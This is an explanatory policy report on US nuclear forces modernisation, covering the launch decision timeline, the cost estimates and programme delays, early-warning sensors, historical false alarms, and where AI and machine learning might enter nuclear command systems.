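# US nuclear modernisation and the use of AI in nuclear command systems

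## How a nuclear order is given, and what is being replaced

The United States keeps nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which the military calls the triad. It is now replacing most of that force, along with the warheads, the factories that make them and the command system through which a president would order their use. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that operating and modernising all of it will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. The command system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), includes the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures by which a president learns of an attack and directs nuclear forces. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates those forces, has been responsible for NC3 since 2018.

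The factories need as much rebuilding as the weapons. After the Cold War the government refurbished warheads piecemeal and let parts of the production complex lapse, as the Pentagon acknowledged in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. The first priority is the plutonium pit, the core of a warhead's first stage. The country lost the ability to make pits when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1992. The government plans to restore it at two sites, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Savannah River in South Carolina, so that a failure at one does not stop production. Uranium, lithium, tritium, high explosives and radiation-hardened electronics have their own building programmes.

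### Who can give the order

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. This rule, known as sole authority, is based largely on policy tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces its first written form to 1948, when the National Security Council resolved that the decision belonged to the president. The Defense Department restated the rule in 2024.

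The president's authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. Harry Truman had little part in the July 1945 order to drop the first atomic bombs on Japan, which the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved. That August he claimed authority over any further use, and Knight-Boyle thinks resentment at having been left out was probably a major reason.

Neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the research service expects that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Military lawyers also review the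 prepared strike options in peacetime, which leaves officers less to object to when an order comes.

### Always and never

The designers of a nuclear command system have two competing aims. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020), a think tank, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. Specialists call the first aim positive control and the second negative control.

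Most features of the system strengthen either negative or positive control at some cost to the other. For negative control, electronic locks called permissive action links have prevented the weapons from being armed without a code since the 1960s. Two people must also act together at critical steps, and no one person knows enough to complete them alone. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) points out that the locks add friction on purpose, but a lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal crew that has lost touch with the president. For positive control, the Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centres are out of action, but this adds another route for launch orders that must be guarded.

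### The five functions of NC3

In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* the Pentagon listed five essential functions for the command system:

- Warning: detecting a launch and working out what is coming and where it will land.
- Planning: preparing strike options and adapting them in a crisis.
- Conferencing: connecting the president with commanders and advisers so that they can decide.
- Orders: getting the president's decision to the forces, which then carry it out.
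- Management and direction of forces: keeping crews and weapons assigned, maintained and ready, and knowing their state.

The previous administration wrote the review. *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) relayed an NBC report that the Pentagon was drafting a classified nuclear strategy with more emphasis on tactical weapons. Even so, the five functions look stable. The first Trump administration's 2018 review listed nearly the same ones, and the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters describes them in different words.

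Nobody designed the equipment behind these functions as a single system, and counts of it vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives "what some estimate as 250" systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives over 250 components, and other accounts give over 200. The counts probably differ partly because some warning radars also serve missile defence and may or may not be included, and because a "component" need not be a "system".

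### A missile attack, minute by minute

The details of the launch procedure are classified, but former officials have described enough of it for outsiders to reconstruct. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for the US launch decision in a Russian missile attack that comes with little prior warning. Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command.

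Within a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the rising missiles. The data go at once to STRATCOM, to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. By minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

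If confidence is medium or high, someone alerts the president between minutes 4 and 9 and dials in whichever advisers can be found. Accounts differ on how the president is reached. Blair thought STRATCOM's commander might ring the president directly, even on a mobile phone. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once held that command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the Pentagon command centre follows a formal process, contacting the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects the secure line. In a slower crisis, senior officials would confer first and bring the president in if they needed to. Blair noted that in both exercises and real events some advisers fail to join in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

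At minute 9 STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their likely consequences, mainly the civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends a response. Blair allowed one minute for this. The options come from a "black book" in the "football", the briefcase a military aide carries wherever the president goes. Jimmy Carter found the original war plans too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut them down to a short list that one former aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who wants none of these options can ask STRATCOM for a new one. Its planners can prepare a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but one that needs hundreds of weapons for new objectives would take longer than the crisis allows.

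Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. This provides the second, physically independent confirmation that the military calls dual phenomenology. The president deliberates from about minute 10 to minute 17, and so may have to choose before the radar evidence is complete.

At minute 17 the president tells the Pentagon command centre which option to carry out. The officers there issue a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a plastic card known as the biscuit. The code only proves the president's identity and does not unlock any weapon. By minute 20 the centre has turned the decision into an emergency action message, a coded text of about 150 characters, and sent it directly to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The message contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the unlocking and authentication codes.

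Crews receive the message within seconds. They take sealed codes from a locked safe, compare them with those in the message and confirm by minute 22 that it is genuine. STRATCOM also retransmits the order. Blair claimed to know personally of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly relayed a practice launch order as a real one. The account rests on Blair's word alone, but negative control exists to catch this kind of error.

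The land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines begin firing at about minute 35, and bombers based in the United States reach their launch points eight to twelve hours later.

### How long the president has

Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes to decide. In The Japan Times (2017), Blair put the maximum at ten, and the Congressional Research Service attributes a figure of less than ten to "some analysts". Each figure is an estimate, calculated by taking a missile's flight time, roughly 30 minutes from Russia, and subtracting the estimated time for everything else that has to happen.

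The president's deadline depends on the land-based missiles. If warheads start landing at minute 27 and the silos need five minutes to empty, the crews must be ready to fire by minute 22. If it takes another five minutes for the president to prove their identity, the command centre to send the message and the crews to check it, the president must decide by minute 17. If any of these estimates is off by a minute, the deadline moves by a minute.

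Missiles from submarines close to the US coast might arrive in half the time. Blair estimated that the steps before and after the president's deliberation take about 20 minutes in total. A 15-minute attack on the silos would therefore leave the president no time to deliberate if the missiles in them were to be launched before they were hit, unless every step ran faster than Blair supposed. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection until they hit.

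The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before they can be destroyed, which no rule requires. Dumbacher stresses in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the remaining forces, mainly submarines, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States need not rely on launching under attack. A limited strike, or one that grew out of a war in Europe, might also leave more time. A president considering using nuclear weapons first would not face a deadline set by incoming missiles.

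Much of the argument over sole authority concerns this last case. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most scenarios would not require an immediate decision and would leave time to involve several decision-makers. Hardly anyone proposes consulting Congress with missiles in the air. The dispute over prompt launch is separate. Critics fear that a president hurried by a false alarm could start a war by mistake. Defenders reply that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about time pressure, because although a president is free to wait, the system was built for speed and the first briefing would come with a deadline.

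### Why everything came due together

The United States bought much of its present force in two waves, in the 1970s and the 1980s, and then put off replacing it. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade of NC3 to the Reagan years. After the Cold War, attention shifted to counterterrorism, and ownership of the command system was spread across the services. By 2022, the Pentagon described most of its nuclear systems as past their original design life, with "little or no margin" left before they had to be replaced.

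| Part | In service now | First in service | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Minuteman III | 1970 | Sentinel |
| Missile submarine | Ohio class | 1981 | Columbia class |
| Stealth bomber | B-2 | 1993 | B-21 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | ALCM | 1982 | Long-Range Standoff weapon |
| National airborne command post | E-4B | 1970s | E-4C |
| Relay aircraft for submarines | E-6B | 1989, as the E-6A | E-130J |
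| Missile-warning satellites | SBIRS | 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR |
| Protected communications satellites | AEHF | 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom |

The Air Force expected the Minuteman III to serve for ten years, but it has served for more than fifty, with new motors and guidance. The Navy designed the Ohio submarines to serve for 30 years and later extended that to 42. The oldest of the 14 boats that still carry nuclear missiles reached that age in 2026. A submarine's hull and reactor are harder to keep in service than a missile, so the schedule for replacing the submarines has little slack.

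Electronics age differently because their suppliers disappear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found in 2016 that a system for sending messages to nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks, and that spare parts were hard to find because they were obsolete. The Air Force stopped using the disks in 2019. Much of the rest of NC3 also began as analogue equipment and, as Hays notes, is only now going digital. Digital systems should be faster and easier to connect, but they are also exposed to kinds of cyberattack that could not affect the older, simpler hardware.

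The main argument for replacing the satellites is that they are few, large and expensive, and Chinese and Russian weapons could disable them. Age is not the reason, since they are barely fifteen years old.

### The rules for cost and schedule

A large Pentagon weapon programme normally passes through three decision points. Milestone A allows work to mature its technology, Milestone B allows full engineering development, and Milestone C allows production. Milestone B matters most for tracking spending, because the Pentagon then fixes a baseline for cost, schedule and performance against which auditors measure later growth. The official who approves Milestone B must also certify that the programme is affordable and that its key technology has worked in a realistic setting. A faster procedure for prototypes skips Milestone B, so a programme that uses it can run for years before a full baseline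 exists.

The Nunn-McCurdy law of 1982 sets out what happens when a programme's cost per unit grows too far above its baseline. Cutting the number of missiles or aircraft can therefore trigger it even when total spending holds steady. Growth of 15% over the current baseline, or 30% over the original one, is a "significant" breach, and the Pentagon must notify Congress. Growth of 25% over the current baseline, or 50% over the original, is a "critical" breach, and the secretary of defense must either end the programme or certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those losing money to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. A certified programme loses its latest milestone approval and has to win it again. Most programmes with a critical breach survive.

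### Three kinds of automation

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, and most of what they do is rule-based. Programmers write out each step, and the same input always gives the same output. Examples include software that calculates where a missile will land from its speed and direction, and software that checks whether two codes match. Such software can fail because of a bad chip, a bad input or a rule that nobody thought to write, but engineers can trace the fault step by step.

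In machine learning, engineers fit a model's many adjustable numbers to examples instead of writing rules. The examples might be thousands of heat signatures that people have labelled as rocket launches or as something else. The fitted model can pick up patterns too subtle to write down as rules. Its reliability depends on how closely new cases resemble the examples. Because its logic is spread across all those numbers, testers mostly have to judge it by its error rate.

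Language models are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model can therefore summarise intelligence reports, draft plans, answer questions and do many other tasks its makers never tested. It can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and may answer the same question differently when asked again.

The label "AI" can cover any of these, which makes official statements about AI in nuclear command hard to interpret. US policy keeps a human in the loop for steps critical to a president's decision, whatever software is used. In Dumbacher's assessment, most of the upgrades now under way move equipment from analogue to digital and involve no learning system. Dumbacher expects learning systems to be used in nuclear planning, in combining intelligence data and in early warning.

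## What the whole modernisation costs and which parts are late

The $946 billion estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which by law must estimate the ten-year cost of US nuclear forces every two years. CBO (2025) started from the five-year budget requests that the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which makes the warheads, sent to Congress in March 2024. For the other five years, CBO followed the departments' long-range plans for each weapon and assumed that staffing and upkeep would stay at 2029 levels while their costs rose slightly faster than inflation. The total is the cost of the plans as they stood in early 2024, including expected inflation. CBO does not offer it as a forecast of future budgets, because administrations change their plans and programmes overrun.

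### What the $946 billion buys

The table sets the 2025 estimate beside the one from two years earlier, by CBO (2023).

| Billions of dollars | Estimate for 2023–2032 | Estimate for 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and supporting the forces | 305 | 357 |
| Modernising delivery systems and their weapons | 247 | 309 |
| Modernising laboratories and factories | 49 | 72 |
| Modernising command and warning systems | 59 | 79 |
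| Allowance for cost growth | 96 | 129 |
| Total | 756 | 946 |

Modernisation accounts for $460 billion of the 2025 total. Operation and support account for another $357 billion, which covers crews, maintenance, minor upgrades and much of the weapons laboratories' routine work. Including operation and warheads, submarines cost the most at $228 billion, followed by land-based missiles at $140 billion and bombers at $65 billion.

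The bomber figure is low because the B-52 and the B-21 also carry conventional weapons, and CBO counts only a quarter of their cost as nuclear. Counting all of it would raise the bomber figure to $149 billion and the ten-year total to $1.04 trillion. CBO also leaves out missile defence, arms control and the clean-up of Cold War weapons plants. Totals from different sources can't be compared without checking these choices, which can change the result by more than the cost of the new cruise missile.

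The yearly cost would rise from $66 billion in 2025 to a peak of $91 billion in 2031, before any allowance for overruns. Nuclear forces received 3.9% of US defence funding in 2014, when most of the replacements were still being planned. CBO puts the share at 7.4% for 2025 and 9.1% for 2031.

### The allowance for overruns

If every programme kept to its budget, the plans would cost $817 billion. The other $129 billion is CBO's allowance for likely overruns, based on how far similar programmes exceeded their planned costs in the past. CBO worked out separate rates for four kinds of Pentagon spending (personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, and research and development) and for the various types of Energy Department work. Applying those rates added $78 billion, or about 14%, to the Pentagon's planned spending and $51 billion, or about 21%, to the Energy Department's.

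The Pentagon's totals include no allowance for overruns that managers have not yet identified, because the department budgets for planned work at the price it expects to pay. CBO does the same for individual programmes such as submarines, bombers and command systems, and adds an allowance only to its grand total.

An average cannot show which programmes will overrun, and the current ones may do better or worse than their predecessors. The allowance may be too low, because the 2025 estimate leaves out $34 billion (in 2020 dollars) of cost growth that a Pentagon review found in Sentinel, the new land-based missile, after the budget request had gone to Congress. If all of that growth came before the end of 2034, it would use up more than two-fifths of the Pentagon's part of the allowance, and the remainder would have to cover every other military programme. Some of it will probably come after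 2034, because Sentinel is also running late.

CBO's method may also have changed. In 2023 it used its own independent cost estimates for some of the largest programmes and historical averages for everything else, but its 2025 report describes only the averages. Part of the rise in the allowance from $96 billion to $129 billion may therefore come from a change in method.

### How much of the rise since 2023 is real

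CBO's ten-year cost estimate rose by $190 billion, or 25%, in two years. Shifting the period covered accounts for $65 billion of the increase, because the 2025 estimate drops 2023 and 2024, which together cost $109 billion, and adds 2033 and 2034, which are expected to cost $174 billion. CBO attributes $38 billion of that $65 billion to programmes being further into development and production, when yearly spending is higher, and about $27 billion to inflation.

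Comparing only the eight years that both estimates cover, 2025 to 2032, gives a better measure of real growth because it removes most of the effect of inflation and of the normal build-up of programmes. Planned spending for those years rose by $93 billion, or 17%, so roughly half of the headline increase is real growth. The same comparison between the 2021 and 2023 estimates showed a rise of $49 billion, or about 10%, so growth in the plans has sped up.

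The $93 billion growth includes decisions to buy more as well as higher costs for the same things. The largest part, $31 billion, is for the Energy Department's laboratories and factories. Command and warning systems account for almost as much, $29 billion, though they started from a far smaller base. Submarines added $15 billion and land-based missiles $8 billion, and CBO expects the missile figure to rise once the Pentagon has finished restructuring Sentinel. Short-range weapons added another $7 billion, mostly because Congress revived a sea-launched cruise missile that the Biden administration had cancelled.

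### What the command system costs

CBO estimates that NC3 will cost $154 billion over ten years. About half of that, the $79 billion in the table above, is for modernisation, and the rest is for operating and maintaining the systems. Early warning accounts for $78 billion of the total, communications for $41 billion, and command and control for $35 billion.

CBO has published a comparable figure every two years since the mid-2010s. The 2015 figure was $52 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBO Estimates Costs of Nuclear Forces*.

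| CBO report | Years covered | NC3, billions of dollars | All nuclear forces, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2024 | 52 | 348 |
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | 58 | 400 |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | 77 | 494 |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | 94 | 634 |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | 117 | 756 |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | 154 | 946 |

The costs of NC3 and of the whole force have both nearly tripled. NC3 has stayed at about 15% of the total, rising slightly to 16% in 2025, so there is little evidence in these figures that spending on the command system is crowding out spending on weapons.

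In 2023 CBO also began counting new constellations of missile-warning and missile-tracking satellites in low and medium orbits, which will supplement the existing warning satellites much higher up. By 2025 the Space Force had firmer plans to expand them greatly, and the estimate for early warning rose by $20 billion, more than half of the $37 billion increase in NC3. Programmes to replace the command aircraft and the protected communications satellites were also moving into more expensive stages. CBO includes only half the cost of the low-orbit satellites in the $154 billion, because they also help missile defence.

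The shift in the years covered explains less of the increase for NC3 than for the force as a whole. Of the $37 billion rise in the NC3 estimate between the last two reports, $29 billion falls in the eight years that both cover. CBO attributes the rise to programmes that are ramping up or whose plans have become clearer, and does not separate overruns from additions. The reports therefore do not show how much of the NC3 increase is the same equipment at a higher price.

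The $154 billion also excludes any allowance for overruns. If NC3 programmes overran at the average rate CBO uses for the Pentagon's nuclear spending, the figure would be nearer $175 billion. That is a rough guide, since satellites, aircraft and radios have different records of cost growth. CBO's next estimate is due in 2027.

### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

For the 2026 budget year, which began in October 2025, the administration asked for $87 billion for nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (2025). Of that, $25 billion was for the Energy Department's weapons programmes and about $62 billion for the Pentagon. The sum is already close to the $91 billion peak that CBO expected in 2031, probably in part because the association counts the full $10.3 billion request for the B-21, while CBO would count a quarter of it.

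Liang (2026) reports in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* that the administration asked for $71.4 billion for the Pentagon's nuclear programmes for 2027, 15% more than a year earlier, and attributes the increase to programmes entering full-scale production. The clearest case is the Columbia submarine, for which Congress enacted $9.6 billion in 2026. The 2027 request is $16.1 billion, which would pay in full for the fourth boat. Spending on a second life extension of the Trident II missile, which the submarines carry, would rise from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion as the work moves from research to production. Spending on Sentinel would fall slightly.

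Some of the money comes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax bills by a simple majority. A reconciliation act in July 2025 provided $4.5 billion to expand B-21 production, $2 billion for the sea-launched cruise missile and $400 million for its warhead. These one-off sums distort comparisons between years. Regular funding for the B-21 would rise from $5.6 billion in 2026 to $6.1 billion in 2027, but the 2026 figure is about $10 billion with the reconciliation money included, so total funding would fall. The Navy requested no 2027 funding for the sea-launched missile because it is still spending the 2025 reconciliation money. It expects to request another $6.1 billion for research by 2031.

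The administration also wanted Congress to pass $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion Pentagon budget for 2027 through reconciliation. Lindsey Graham, who chairs the Senate Budget Committee, left extra defence money out of the bill he released in April. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate panel on defence spending, said the regular process was the right way to fund the military. Most of the $350 billion would go to the defence industry, autonomous weapons, AI, munitions and missile defence. The nuclear programmes would get only small additions, so they would lose little directly if the plan failed. They could lose more indirectly if the other programmes then had to compete with them for regular funds.

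As of early December 2026, Congress has not finished the annual defence authorisation bill. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, which leaves Republicans only a few weeks to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. The size of the future force is also undecided. The Air Force's target is still 100 B-21s, but the head of STRATCOM has asked for more and the commander in the Pacific has called for 200. A senior Pentagon official told a House panel in April that the Navy might buy three Columbia submarines beyond the planned 12. CBO's estimate does not include the extra bombers or submarines.

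### Which weapons are late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes worth over $2.4 trillion. GAO found that the average major programme is now expected to take just over 12 years from its start to a first usable version, compared with about 11 years for programmes that have already reached that point.

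GAO closely examined 32 major programmes. Only two had officially delayed their first usable version by more than a year, but another eight had delayed the tests or production decisions that lead up to it, and six were still working out a new date. When the earlier steps slip and the final date doesn't change, less time is left for testing and repairs, and GAO expects more final dates to move. Several of the nuclear programmes below have not changed their final dates, but that is weak evidence that they are on schedule.

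| Programme | Earlier date | Latest date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia submarine | First boat delivered about autumn 2027 | March 2029, or end of 2028 if a recovery plan works | $126.4bn to $146.4bn to build 12 boats |
| Long-Range Standoff cruise missile | First capability by November 2030 | November 2030 | $9.8bn to $11.8bn for procurement |
| B-52 engines | Full development from 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | About $11bn to over $15.4bn |
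| B-52 radar | Production from about 2023 | Budget year 2026 | Up more than 30%, to about $2.9bn |
| Sea-launched cruise missile | First capability by September 2034 | September 2034, with a limited version in 2032 | $15bn to $20bn |

**Columbia submarine.** The first boat was at least 18 months behind its contract date in July 2025, and the second was 8% behind schedule that November. To catch up, the two shipbuilders moved all the major sections of the first boat to one yard in Groton, Connecticut, where workers had spare time. The sections arrived by November 2025, ahead of schedule but unfinished, so the yard must now complete work planned for other sites while it assembles the submarine. GAO warns that finishing sections out of order can cause long delays, because a hull full of equipment leaves workers little room to move. Much of the testing plan is also changing.

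Under the plan, the shipbuilder expects to deliver the boat more than a year before March 2029. The Navy's submarine chief, Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, said in April 2026 that he still expected it by the end of 2028. March 2029 is the safest of the three dates, because the programme office is keeping it as the official date until the builders show consistent improvement, which they had not done when GAO reported.

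The programme still plans for the first Columbia submarine to be ready for operations in October 2030. Delivery on the contract date would have given the Navy about three years to test the boat and train its crew, but delivery in March 2029 would leave 19 months. The Navy plans to start retiring its Ohio submarines in 2027, and CBO noted that it intends to run some of them for longer than it once planned. If Columbia is delayed again, the fallback is to keep old boats at sea, which adds to operating costs.

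**B-21 bomber.** Less is publicly known about the B-21 than about the other programmes. GAO's annual assessment leaves out classified programmes and has no entry for the B-21, so there is no audited public schedule to compare with an original one. The lack of reported delays therefore does not show that the programme is on time. The Air Force is building the first batches at a low rate, and CBO assumes that the aircraft will start joining the fleet in the late 2020s.

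The **Long-Range Standoff cruise missile** (LRSO), which will arm the B-52 and later the B-21, is in better shape than most of the other programmes. When GAO reviewed it, the missile had made nine test flights since October 2024. The first-capability date slipped by four months, mainly because the old aircraft used in testing were often unfit to fly, but officials say they will still meet the November 2030 baseline. They must complete 27 more flights before operational testing starts in September 2027, so the pace will have to rise sharply.

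Air Force leaders also stretched production by a year to save money in the short term, which contributed to a $347 million rise in the programme's cost. The Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had produced estimates of the production cost that differed by $1.9 billion, and programme officials now accept the higher one as the basis for their 2027 request. The Pentagon has said it will buy more than the 1,020 production missiles now planned.

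**B-52 upgrades.** The last B-52 left the factory in 1962, and the Air Force plans to fly the remaining 76 into the 2050s. GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026) lists 13 separate modernisation programmes with a combined cost of nearly $21 billion. New engines and a new radar account for 88% of that cost. Ten of the programmes had trouble with cost, schedule or performance.

The estimated cost of the engine programme has grown by more than 38% since 2018. That growth might have counted as a Nunn-McCurdy breach, but the programme had no baseline to measure it against. It began under the faster prototyping procedure and had still not entered full development when GAO reviewed it. Engineers had to redesign the air inlets after tests showed uneven airflow into the engines, a problem they resolved in June 2025. An Air Force study of whether the upgraded aircraft are affordable then delayed the start of development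 again.

The radar programme did have a baseline, and in May 2025 the Air Force reported a "significant" breach because unit cost had grown by more than 15%. It responded by dropping five of the radar's 25 planned functions, which it may add back in a later upgrade.

The larger dispute is over the Air Force's plan to approve production of both upgrades with little flight testing done. GAO warned that faults found later would mean refitting aircraft and engines already built, and recommended that the Air Force analyse the risks before it commits to producing the engines. The Air Force only partly agreed. Its programme office says that test aircraft will have been flying for 18 months before work begins on the first production B-52. That would limit the number of aircraft needing rework, but not the number of engines and parts already on order. GAO's argument is stronger, because the Air Force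 accepted the risk in 2023 based on a cost that has since grown by about $3 billion.

**Sea-launched cruise missile.** The first Trump administration proposed this weapon in 2018, the Biden administration cancelled it in 2022, and Congress then ordered the Pentagon to have it in service by September 2034. The Navy plans to put it on Virginia-class attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons today, and on a proposed new battleship. The programme formally started in December 2025, four months early, but officials told GAO that the schedule was aggressive.

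In 2021 CBO estimated that the missile and its warhead would cost about $10 billion over the decade to 2030. The Navy's early estimate for the whole programme is $15 billion to $20 billion, and an early estimate for the warhead alone is nearly $5 billion. These figures cover different periods and different work, so they do not prove an overrun. The Navy has not yet decided how the submarines will deploy with the missile, and it will need new or modified buildings to handle the weapon.

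### Warheads and the factories that make them

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains warheads, has to coordinate its work with the missile programmes. The W80-4, the warhead for the LRSO, is a refurbished version of an older design, and officials say the first one will be finished in the 2027 budget year. In early 2026, 80% of its critical technologies were mature, more than double the share a year earlier. The programme's expected end moved from about 2032 in CBO's 2023 report to about 2033 in its 2025 report. NNSA plans to adapt the same family of warheads for the sea-launched missile, which should save design work but adds another missile to supply. The W93, a newer warhead for the submarines' missiles, accounts for most of a $7 billion rise in the Energy Department's submarine costs.

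Plutonium pit production is further behind. Congress set a legal target of 80 pits a year by 2030. NNSA told Congress in 2021 that it would miss the date because the Savannah River plant would not be finished until between 2032 and 2035. The shortfall matters most for newly built warheads. A refurbished warhead can often reuse its old pit, so the W80-4 does not have to wait for the new plants.

The construction programme around these plants has also overrun. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 NNSA projects that cost at least $100 million each and more than $30 billion together. Sixteen had approved budgets and schedules. Their combined cost overrun rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delay rose from 9 years to 30. The 30 years is the sum of the delays on separate projects, many of them running at the same time.

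Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee account for about 80% of the excess cost and 40% of the delay. Those figures imply that the two buildings are about six years late on average and that the other 14 projects together have roughly $1 billion of overruns. Seven of those 14 have gone more than 20% over their original budgets, or are expected to. GAO traced the overruns to poor management by the contractors who run the sites, poor work by their suppliers, and higher prices for equipment and materials.

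The remaining 12 projects have no approved baseline yet, so the $4.8 billion includes nothing for them. Eight of them were on hold, had design changes or design problems, or had problems whose cost was still being estimated.

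## Missile warning satellites and radars, and AI in judging an attack

CBO expects early warning to account for about half the cost of the command system over ten years. The money pays for satellites that detect the heat of a rocket, radars that detect the missile itself, and the computers and staff needed to judge from those signals whether an attack is under way.

### From a hot plume to a confidence level

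A long-range missile burns its engines for only about three to five minutes. The exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors to detect it against the Earth from 22,000 miles up. Satellites at that height, in geosynchronous orbit, circle at the rate the Earth turns, so each one can watch the same region continuously. Software uses the brightness and movement of the hot spot to estimate where the missile took off, what type it is and roughly where it is going. Once the engines stop, the missile coasts through space and cools, and older types of satellite can no longer track it.

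Ground radars detect the missile again later. They send out radio pulses, time the echoes to get the distance, and use the change in frequency to get the speed. These radars cannot detect anything below their horizon. A missile 1,000 km up comes into view only within about 3,700 km, so a radar in North America cannot detect a missile from Russia until it is well into its flight. From then on the missile follows an almost purely ballistic path, and the radar can predict the point of impact far better than the satellite could.

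The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA) combines these measurements with data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is meant to assess whether an attack is occurring against North America or against US assets or allies. It relies on dual phenomenology, which means using radar to check infrared detections independently, because the two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when the moon rose in its beam, but the moon has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect.

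Officers make the final judgement and report how confident they are. They check whether each sensor is working, whether other sensors agree, and whether an attack is plausible given world events. On Blair's timetable, their first report is due before the radars can detect a missile from Russia, so it relies on infrared data alone.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, and none had detected a missile. After about six minutes, they concluded that the alarm was false. NORAD later moved this kind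 of testing to a separate facility.

On 3 June 1980 the display at the bomber headquarters showed two incoming missiles, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent warning data from NORAD to other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages showing zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The officers noticed that the count jumped about in a way it would not in a real attack, that different command posts had different numbers, and that the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to trace it. The engineers then added checks to catch corrupted messages.

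Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one US missile launch and then four more, and its computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors because he did not yet trust the new system and reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars, which would have needed several more minutes to detect real missiles, found none. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

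Petrov's false alarm came from a sensor, which is the kind of error dual phenomenology is designed to catch. In the two American cases, the satellites and radars worked correctly, but false data entered through computers and communication lines that carried the results of both, so having two kinds of sensor did not keep the alarm from reaching the screens. People caught the error by bypassing the shared equipment and asking each site what it had detected. For dual phenomenology to work, the two channels have to stay separate from the sensor to the officer.

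Smaller alarms were routine. A 1980 Senate review counted 3,703 low-level alerts in the 18 months to June of that year. Of these, 147 were serious enough for officers to confer on whether they might be an attack.

### Replacing the high satellites

The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which replaced a generation that the military began launching in 1970. SBIRS consists of ten satellites and sensors carried on other satellites. Some are in geosynchronous orbit, and others follow long elliptical orbits that keep them over the far north for hours at a time. The programme's estimated cost rose from roughly $5 billion to almost $19 billion, and its first geosynchronous satellite reached orbit in 2011, about nine years late.

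Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) satellites will replace the Space-Based Infrared System. They have a similar design but more sensitive sensors. The Space Force first planned three geosynchronous satellites but later cut the number to two, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2024. Two more will cover the polar regions.

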